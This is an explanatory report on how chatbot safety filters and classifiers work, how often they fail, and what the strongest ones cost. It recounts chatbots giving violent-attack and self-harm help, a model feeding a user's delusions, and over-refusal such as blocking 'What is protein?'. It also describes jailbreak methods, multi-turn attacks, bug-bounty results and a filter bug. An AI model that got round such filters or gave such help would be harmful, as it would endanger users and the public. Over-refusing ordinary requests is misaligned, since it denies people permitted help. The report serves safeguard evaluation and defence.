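# Safety filters for large language models: whether they can be made robust, and by whom

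## What is a safety filter, and what would make one robust?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast collection of text to predict what comes next. This lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Large developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train their own leading models, sell access to them through chatbots like ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other companies' software use the models. The same ability that lets a model explain how vaccines work also lets it explain things its developer doesn't want it to, such as how to make a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards around their models, including safety filters.

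A safety filter is a system, separate from the model's own training, that blocks or reroutes harmful requests or answers. Most are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, in this case allowed and blocked. An input filter reads the user's request, and an output filter reads the model's answer. The image generator in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* has simple versions of both, one that checks everything that goes in and another that checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The industry usually calls these filters "guardrails", though that term sometimes includes other safeguards too.

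Because the filter is separate, a developer can change it without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

Critics say that safety filters mostly fail, and that companies building products on someone else's model can do little about it. Much of that dispute depends on which part of the system failed and whom it failed to stop.

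### One request, step by step

Suppose a graduate student asks ChatGPT why her cultures of a respiratory virus keep dying. The request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose depending on who asks and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a model released that September, lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help the company restricts.

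A fast classifier first checks whether her message touches biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity, at all. It does, so the message goes on to closer inspection, whereas a request for a sonnet would pass straight through. Anthropic can reroute a request at this point. When its biology classifier flags a request to the model Fable 5, the system sends the request to a model that is less capable in biology, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. Both developers write their own rules on which topics count.

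The model then reads the conversation and answers, answers in part, or declines. It declines because of refusal training, in which the developer teaches it to turn down harmful requests. This training is a safeguard but not a filter, because it is built into the model and remains part of it wherever the model is used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

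While the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text, so only whoever runs the model can use one. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at Anthropic, reports that a probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. At OpenAI, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then resumes or stops for good. The company has to train new probes for each model because the patterns differ.

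The output filter checks the model's answer. OpenAI uses a slower, specially trained language model that classifies the answer under a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. Some output filters check the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues got better protection by checking the question and answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the question. The output filter may well block the answer to the student's question, even though she meant no harm.

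Account-level monitoring looks for patterns in how a person uses the service. OpenAI sends an account that crosses certain thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then restrict, suspend or ban the account, or suggest that its owner apply for a vetted-access programme. The student's university could apply to such a programme for biology research.

One company controls all of these steps in ChatGPT. An application-layer company, by contrast, builds its product on a model that another company trained. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) notes in an audit of four chatbots that everything built on a model inherits its refusal training, and that the API is the deployment where the developer adds the least to the model, though it can include filters. The application-layer company can add its own input and output filters or buy them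 from a guardrail vendor, which sells safety filters for use around other companies' models. The application-layer company normally doesn't see the model's activations.

The developer can also cut off the whole product. OpenAI did this to FoloToy, the maker of a talking bear called Kumma, according to Fast Company's *The dangers of AI-powered toys* (2025). Because this can also cut off many innocent users, OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person without shutting down the app for everyone else.

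Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. If refusal training lets through one harmful request in ten and the output filter also lets through one in ten, the pair lets through one in a hundred, provided their mistakes are independent. If both miss the same requests, the output filter adds nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to keep the two from making the same mistakes.

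### Three complaints in one

"The filter does not work" can mean that it misses plainly harmful requests. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for children, had testers pose as children with AI toys. When one asked a toy called Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it answered, "Your roof or a window," and added a warning to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Nobody had tried to trick it. A harmful exchange that gets through is a false negative, and filters built around fixed categories are prone to them because so much harm depends on context. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, give the example of medical guidance that sounds plausible, is wrong, and contains no banned word. (All three work for a vendor, Luminos.AI.)

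Detection also protects nobody unless the company connects it to some action. In 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025) went through the transcripts for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags the chatbot's messages to Brooks.

Another complaint is that the filter fails against someone who deliberately tries to bypass it. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so it is much more valuable to an attacker.

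Users also complain about false positives, where the filter blocks harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade to a weaker model. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Early data from Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no downgrade in more than 95% of sessions. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology-related downgrades fell by about 85% in its tests.

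A filter can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes an analysis of over a thousand Reddit posts. Users generally found that AI tools were effective at blocking obviously malicious content, but fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. A developer can also reduce one type of error by adjusting the classifier's sensitivity, but this increases the other. A filter that blocks everything has no false negatives, so a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate.

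### Robust against whom?

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff defines adversarial robustness as the ability of an AI model or system to defend itself against attacks. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early worldwide competition in attacking language models, and is probably the best-known critic of guardrails. His definition doesn't specify the attacker, which matters because a filter that stops a bored teenager may not stop a state weapons programme. Specifying the attacker means stating what they want, what they already know, how much of the safeguards they can see and how many tries they get.

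OpenAI does some of this. In planning for biological risk, it considers a novice pursuing a known pathogen and, for more capable models, an expert pursuing a novel one. It also gave outside testers more than ordinary users get, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

Robustness has three levels, depending on the opponent a filter faces. At the lowest level, a filter works on ordinary traffic, stopping people who ask for harmful things in plain words and letting everyone else through. The Miko toy's filter did not meet even this standard.

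A more demanding grade of robustness is that beating the filter takes a determined attacker more effort than the result is worth. Safes are rated similarly, by how long they hold out against someone with given tools. OpenAI aims for this grade. It concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and wants finding one to take "considerable time and effort". Cunningham and colleagues measure this effort in hours. Attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks against an older Anthropic system, and 100 hours to find the only one against a newer design.

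A jailbreak can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two jailbreaks in the same study cut a model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Whether an attack is still worthwhile depends on the attacker, so the same filter may be good enough against a prankster and useless against a government.

The highest grade of robustness is a filter that nobody can beat. Cunningham and colleagues say that "no defenses are perfectly robust". The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, takes the same view in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), citing findings by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others that no AI system can be fully secured.

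### Two calculations

Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful (both numbers are invented), and its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. The filter stops 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5. It also blocks 0.0005 × 9,999,900, or about 5,000, harmless ones, so only about one in 54 blocked exchanges is harmful.

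A false-positive rate of 0.05% is realistic. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the share flagged approximates the false-positive rate. The table holds the catch rate at 95% and varies only the false-positive rate.

| Harmless exchanges wrongly blocked | Harmful exchanges stopped per day | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
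|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 38,000 | about 1 in 400 |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 | about 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The filter in the middle row does fairly well, wrongly blocking only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. But a company that treated each block as proof of bad intent would be wrong more than 98% of the time. This is a good argument for adding a further check before blocking, and for banning people only for a pattern of behaviour, not a single flag.

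The other calculation shows how persistence helps an attacker. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 95% at 299. With a filter ten times better, which lets each attempt through with a 0.1% chance, the attacker's chance of success is under 10% over 100 attempts but again reaches 63% over 1,000. OpenAI scores Astra this way in one of its tests, where the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a budget of *n* attempts.

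The assumption that attempts are independent is shaky. People learn from failure, so a skilled attacker's fiftieth attempt is probably better than the first, while someone who keeps retyping the same blocked sentence may never succeed. Account-level monitoring limits the number of attempts. A ban after ten tries holds the attacker's chance of success to just under 10% per account, but they can open another.

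The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. OpenAI worries less about a single response getting past one layer, because it thinks someone seeking a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. If that meant 20 separate answers, and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the attacker would need 2,000 attempts on average. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because the attacker has to find it only once.

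### The critics' four claims

The boldest claim is that filters are largely ineffective. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, a December 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff said without qualification that "Guardrails do not work." He argues partly from the number of possible prompts, which he puts at one followed by a million zeros for a model like GPT-5, so that a filter that stops 99% of them still leaves a practically infinite supply. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish and attackers do not pick them at random. A better measure of a filter is how long a capable person needs to find one prompt that works.

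Schulhoff also says that, in a study with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, human attackers broke every defence in roughly 10 to 30 attempts. If that held for all filters, none would reach the grade at which an attack is no longer worth making. Schulhoff has seen more attacks than most people, and he also sells courses and red-teaming, which means attacking a client's system to find its weaknesses. Other critics are concerned with ordinary use. A watchdog group complained in October 2026 that some protections for children do not work as intended, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

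Another claim is that the root cause is training text from social media. Models get most of their training text in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which they learn to predict text from a vast collection. Some people in online discussions argue that a model trained on unfiltered posts and messages will always contain abusive material, which a filter merely hides. They propose data filtering, which removes chosen material before the model learns from it. Common Sense Media (2026) makes a milder version of the argument, about the internet as a whole rather than social media in particular. It judged 27% of AI toys' outputs unsuitable for children despite guardrails, and called the pairing of AI trained on "adult internet content" with child-friendly packaging a dangerous mismatch.

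Schulhoff also doubts that application-layer companies can solve the problem. If the best AI researchers in the world cannot, he asks, "how can we expect engineers at enterprises to?" He says that only the labs can prevent harmful output from the models they build, and that a user turned away by one company's bot can simply go to ChatGPT. Many products rely on models that their makers did not build. Raicu's *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti* cites a finding by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, that toys marketed for ages 3 to 12 largely run on the same kind of language model as chatbots for adults. Schulhoff allows, however, that very specific guardrails, such as one that stops a bot from discussing competitors, may be of some use, and a toy maker might need something closer to that than to a filter for all of ChatGPT.

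The last claim is that only a technical breakthrough will help. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan argued in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science". Prompt injection usually means text that overrides the instructions an application's developer gave the model, though they use the term broadly enough to cover jailbreaks. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. Schulhoff sees no strong direction in defence research. All three may well be right if the goal is a filter that nobody can beat, but they would need a further argument to show that ordinary engineering cannot make an attack take more time and money than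 it is worth.

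## How often do the filters in public chatbots fail?

Published failure rates for chatbot safeguards run from under 1% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what testers asked, how long they kept asking and what they counted as a failure. Tests of public chatbots by outsiders measure all the safeguards together, because the testers see only the chatbot's reply. When ChatGPT declines a request, they usually can't tell whether refusal training or a filter stopped it, and when it gives a harmful answer, every safeguard has failed.

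### People who simply ask

Harmful requests are easiest to catch when the user doesn't disguise them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots with such requests in November and December 2025, and published the results in March 2026. The researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They did not try to get around any filter. They also signalled an interest in committing violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

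The researchers analysed 720 responses and found actionable help in about 75% of them. Cueto noted in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that eight of the ten products helped more than half the time. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% of its responses and Anthropic's Claude in 68%, according to SOFX, a security news site. Claude had the best result of the ten, but about a third of its responses still contained no refusal. It also actively discouraged the user in 76% of tests.

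Gizmodo fairly described the findings as alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the researchers divided the 720 responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72, or four per scenario. With 72 responses, a refusal rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and more if answers to the same scenario tend to be similar. Claude's lead over My AI could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is too large for that.

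The test did not measure false positives, but that matters less than usual here. A boy who has just hinted at attacking a school is not a borderline case, and refusing to discuss rifles with him does little harm. Finnish court records cited by the Center describe a real case in which a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack.

At the end of 2025, the filters in most public chatbots could fairly be called "largely ineffective" against casual misuse. But two of the ten products already refused more often than not, so catching a plain request for help with a school shooting takes no new science. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI who left in 2024, told CNN that the companies would have known about all of these concerns, but "that doesn't mean that they've invested in building out protections against them."

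### People who keep trying

Users can try again after a chatbot refuses a request. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (November 2026) describes what happened when government investigators did so. They picked the four most-used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid.

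*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prompts from published research, which failed on all four chatbots. They then used what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it did not publish, and got a plan out of every chatbot in under 12 hours, having allowed 24 working hours for each.

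GAO then checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, and by visiting places the chatbots had suggested. Its investigators built nothing and, for reasons of safety and time, did not verify every step. GAO uses "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, not that the attack would succeed. The plans had mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that investigators found roads in the wrong place in one case and, in another, high walls that would make the targets hard to see.

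All four companies' safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing text or suspending an account. After the testing ended and the investigators had obtained what they were looking for, one company suspended their account. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day later, though GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was the cause.

GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. At the middle grade of robustness, getting past a safeguard takes an attacker more effort than the result is worth. These safeguards would not meet that standard, because an attacker would have spent less than 12 hours to save weeks of work.

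Investigators ran the experiment only once with each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Four successes out of four prove that the filters can fail, but they don't give a precise failure rate. If the investigators had only an even chance with each chatbot, they would still succeed with all four one time in 16. GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without revealing which was which, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

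The personas also may not represent real users well. A persona affects only how an account looks to the company, and the people using these accounts were professional investigators who had read the research on attacking chatbots. A real novice might have given up after the first refusals, though a real attacker might have kept going for longer than 12 hours.

GAO asked about homemade bombs and physical attacks on substations, but the most elaborate screening that OpenAI and Anthropic describe is for biology and cybersecurity. GAO's results are therefore weak evidence of how hard it would have been to get help with a virus.

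The companies mostly replied that their products had improved since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that someone persistent enough can extract harmful material by lying about why they want it. It wrote that "we take the finding seriously", but said it could not verify GAO's findings. All of this may be true. Running the same tests on the current models would show whether they have improved, and GAO, which shared its findings with the companies on request, is well placed to do so.

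### What a range from 8% to 88% means

Four tests are too few to show how much chatbots differ under attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) provides far more data. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also made 6,986 attacks that ran over several turns, where a turn is one message and the reply to it.

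Single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks over several turns succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks over several turns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

GPT-5.4 fails more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 in the second column, but a buyer who saw only the first column would think the two models were about equally safe.

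However, the difference between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the two sets of attacks probably differed in difficulty. Three Amazon models resisted attacks over several turns better than single-prompt attacks. Extra turns alone should never lower the success rate, since an attacker can always stop after the first.

The 88% figure is also easy to misread. The Next Web reported it under the headline *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Cisco's researchers did get information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. But the success rates cover many kinds of content, including some, such as swearing, that endanger no one. The single prompts worked best at producing hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

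Conley and Chang tested models, not finished products, so Cisco's figures don't include the content filters and instructions that a company can add to its chatbot. The figures show roughly how much harmful material a filter would have to catch. Suppose a company adds an output filter that misses one harmful answer in ten, and that the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's. With this filter, attacks over several turns would succeed about 1.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, or nearly seven times as often.

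The worst model in Cisco's test failed 11 times as often as the best. A scientific limit is hard to reconcile with so wide a spread, because if language models were bound to fail at some high rate, models built around the same time by broadly similar methods should fail about equally often. Conley and Chang lowered the success rate of attacks over several turns on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points just by switching on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

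Cisco found a similar range in a test of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time against Google's model and 93% of the time against Mistral's, the lowest and highest rates in the test, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. The researchers attributed the differences partly to the labs' priorities, and judged that models were easier to attack when their makers had focused on capability.

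This is good evidence that weaker developers could do much better by copying stronger ones, but not that anyone can block every attack. About one attack in 13 succeeded against even the best model in the test, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within nine attempts. Amy Chang, one of the two researchers, says that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. A low attack success rate may also come partly from refusing harmless requests, which the rate doesn't count.

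Against a determined person, "largely ineffective" fits what GAO found on bombs and the electrical grid in spring 2026, and it fits the weaker models in Cisco's test. It fits less well where a developer has tried hardest. Skilled attackers needed 100 hours to find a single universal jailbreak for Anthropic's newer classifiers, for instance. The strength of a safeguard seems to depend heavily on how much the company cares about that harm.

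### Three bad answers in 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. Yet GAO had obtained a viable attack plan from ChatGPT, as it had from the other three chatbots.

Both findings can be correct, partly because refusals count as passes. If a chatbot refuses 99 times and answers on the hundredth attempt, it scores 99%, even though the attacker got the answer. The longer an attacker has to keep trying, the higher the chatbot's score. That is partly justified, since extra attempts take the attacker time, but the percentage doesn't show whether the attacker eventually succeeded.

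Small failure rates also add up. If each answer has an independent 0.9% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 answers has a 37% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. The chance rises to 95% for 325 answers. One harmful answer may be enough if it supplies the part the attacker was missing.

A conversation can fail even if every answer in it passes. In the rifle conversation with DeepSeek, a grader who saw only the comparison of long-range rifles might well approve it, since a hunter could get the same information from any gun shop. What the user had said earlier made it harmful. Similarly, if the information in GAO's plans was already public, much of the danger came from having it all in one place, in order, with a target attached. A grader who reads one answer at a time has no way to record either problem.

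OpenAI and GAO also judged responses differently. OpenAI compared each response with its policies, while GAO asked whether a person could act on it. An answer can comply with a policy and still be useful to an attacker, in which case the policy may need changing.

The same problem affects filters. An output filter that reads one answer at a time will miss anything that only becomes clear over the conversation. The filter could read everything so far, but this takes much more computation. If it rereads the whole conversation after each exchange, then over 100 exchanges it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 exchanges' worth of text, compared with 100 if it reads each exchange once. Developers can avoid some of this by storing earlier computations, but they would still have to decide how long a remark should count against someone. For example, a novelist who mentions a murder on Monday should still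 be able to ask about train times on Thursday.

A better evaluation would score the whole conversation by whether the user ended up with something dangerous, and report how long it took. GAO's test comes close to this, so its results are more informative than four results would usually be. Conley and Chang tested whole conversations but counted individual attacks. Their conversations contained an average of 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could be higher than the percentages in the table.

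### People who are not attacking anything

Whole conversations matter most for users who are not trying to get past a safeguard. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. By 2024, its internal testing had already shown that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to The Next Web. The testers were looking for weaknesses, but a lonely or distressed person can have an equally long conversation without intending to.

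Refusals probably weaken in long conversations because a language model predicts each reply from all the text before it. At the start, that text is mostly the developer's instructions and a question or two, much like the examples from which the model learned to refuse. After several hundred messages, it is mostly the conversation itself. If the chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with someone, its most likely reply is to agree again. A separate filter that checks each answer doesn't weaken in this way, but it can miss a slow drift in which no message is much worse than the last.

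Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT shows what this can do to a person, but one case can't show how common the problem is. In an earlier test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station KPUG. The chatbot typically warned the user and then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. A filter that treated the warning as a sign of safety would have missed the plan that followed.

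The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the guardrails "completely ineffective". That overstates his own figures, since his researchers judged nearly half of the responses not dangerous, but "largely ineffective" is reasonable for vulnerable users of ChatGPT at the time. These should be among the easier cases to catch, because a teenager who asks how to hurt herself isn't probing for weaknesses and won't spend 12 hours on it. The evidence is thinner than for violent attacks, since it comes from one campaigning group's test of one product, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

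Some of the later changes go beyond filtering single answers. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence and to add new limits on information about violence and weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The company also said it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter. The referrals address an earlier failure. OpenAI staff had flagged the account of a suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months before the attack, and the company banned the account without telling the police, according to the Center's summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

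A count of referrals doesn't show how often the safeguards still fail late in a conversation, though. OpenAI could measure this by giving ChatGPT the same request at the start of a conversation and again after 50, 200 and 500 messages, and publishing the refusal rate at each point. The new rule also covers only fixation on violence, so it probably wouldn't have stopped Brooks's conversations, which were about saving the world.

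## How do the strongest filters work, and what do they cost?

Some of the best published results for safety filters come from Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version that withstood the first big public test blocked too many harmless requests to be usable. Its successor blocks very few harmless requests and costs little to run. Applying the same approach to a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, caused other problems for Anthropic, including annoyed customers and a dispute with the US government.

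### From written rules to a working filter

A classifier learns from examples of what to allow and what to block. Few people ask a chatbot for help with nerve gas, so real requests provide little to train on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that starts instead from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The paper's rules on chemical weapons allow a model to explain high-school chemistry or list common medications, but forbid it to help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. The list of allowed topics is essential because a classifier that learns only what to forbid tends to block anything that looks similar.

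A language model without refusal training then wrote requests covering every category in the rules, together with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers translated these examples, reworded them and put them into the form of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same request in different forms. They also had a model invent new attacks and added ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

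The first generation had an input filter and an output filter, both of them language models retrained for this one job. The output filter works while the answer is still appearing. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far:

P(harmful | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

The system stops the answer at the first token where this probability passes a set threshold. Users can read the answer as it is generated, but the filter has to classify it from an incomplete text, and stopping the answer can't remove what users have already read.

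### The 3,000 hours

Anthropic tested an early version with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why they report "over 3,000".

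None of the 113 reports attackers submitted contained all ten answers, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the most successful attacker got six across all their reports. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had raised a flag, a kind of error programmers can fix without new research.

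However, the system in this test refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The paper's much better figures, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computation, describe a later version that covered only chemical weapons and that the researchers tested with automated attacks instead of people. The paper does not show that a single filter both survived 3,000 hours of human attack and refused hardly anything, though someone who reads the abstract quickly could conclude that it does.

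The later version was still a large improvement on refusal training alone. Anthropic reports that automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons from the bounty, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic, so broader coverage seems to increase wrongful blocking.

The paper also has evidence on defence in depth. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with an output filter as well. The output filter therefore caught about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two safeguards, so the three did not all fail on the same attacks.

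Like OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues expect even an imperfect filter to hinder someone who needs many answers. If a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, roughly what the best attacker managed, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers present this as an illustration, and it probably overstates the filter's protection, since one jailbreak may work for several steps and an attacker may be able to find a missing answer in a textbook.

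Attackers later found universal jailbreaks against the first generation of filters. Cunningham and colleagues report four, and Anthropic mentions another from a bug bounty.

### Reading the question and the answer together

The first generation's main weakness was that one filter checked only the request and the other only the answer. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the request as the answer is generated.

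A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation, though, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

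Almost all of that computation was wasted, because few people ask Claude about weapons. So the researchers built a cascade in which, as at OpenAI, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only some exchanges to an expensive one. If *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one and *e* the share of exchanges that the cheap check escalates, the expected cost per exchange is:

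*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In the first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With *c*₂ set to 1, the expected cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or 77%, of that total. Escalating fewer exchanges would therefore save little, since the cost would be 0.33 even with no escalations.

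The next saving had to come from the first stage, so the researchers used an activation probe there. The probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so *c*₁ is close to zero. In an example based on one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 380,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The final system's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which gives an expected compute of 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

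| Design | Cost of first check (*c*₁) | Share escalated (*e*) | Expected cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive classifier reads everything | none | 100% | 1 |
| Small classifier screens first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Activation probe screens first | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

By this formula, the last design uses about one-eighteenth as much computation as the first. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction, more than 40-fold, because they also switched to a newer classifier and more efficient software, which together reduced computation about threefold. Multiplying eighteen by three gives 54, so the rounded inputs probably make the cascade look slightly better than it was. The 40-fold figure is relative to the single exchange classifier; relative to the older pair of filters, which used less computation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system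 adds roughly 1% extra computation on traffic to its model Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

A cascade can also work with an oversensitive first stage. If the probe flags a harmless question, the user doesn't notice, because the second stage checks the exchange before the system blocks anything.

For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the external classifier 0.45. This works better than either alone or two external classifiers combined, because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. To stop single odd words from setting off the probe, the researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens during training, so that only a sustained run of suspicious text would count as harmful.

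### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. The paper reports that they found no universal jailbreak, which it defined strictly as a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

The attackers found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. The paper defines "high-risk" as working on six or seven of the questions. That might be enough for someone planning a real attack, depending on which answers were missing.

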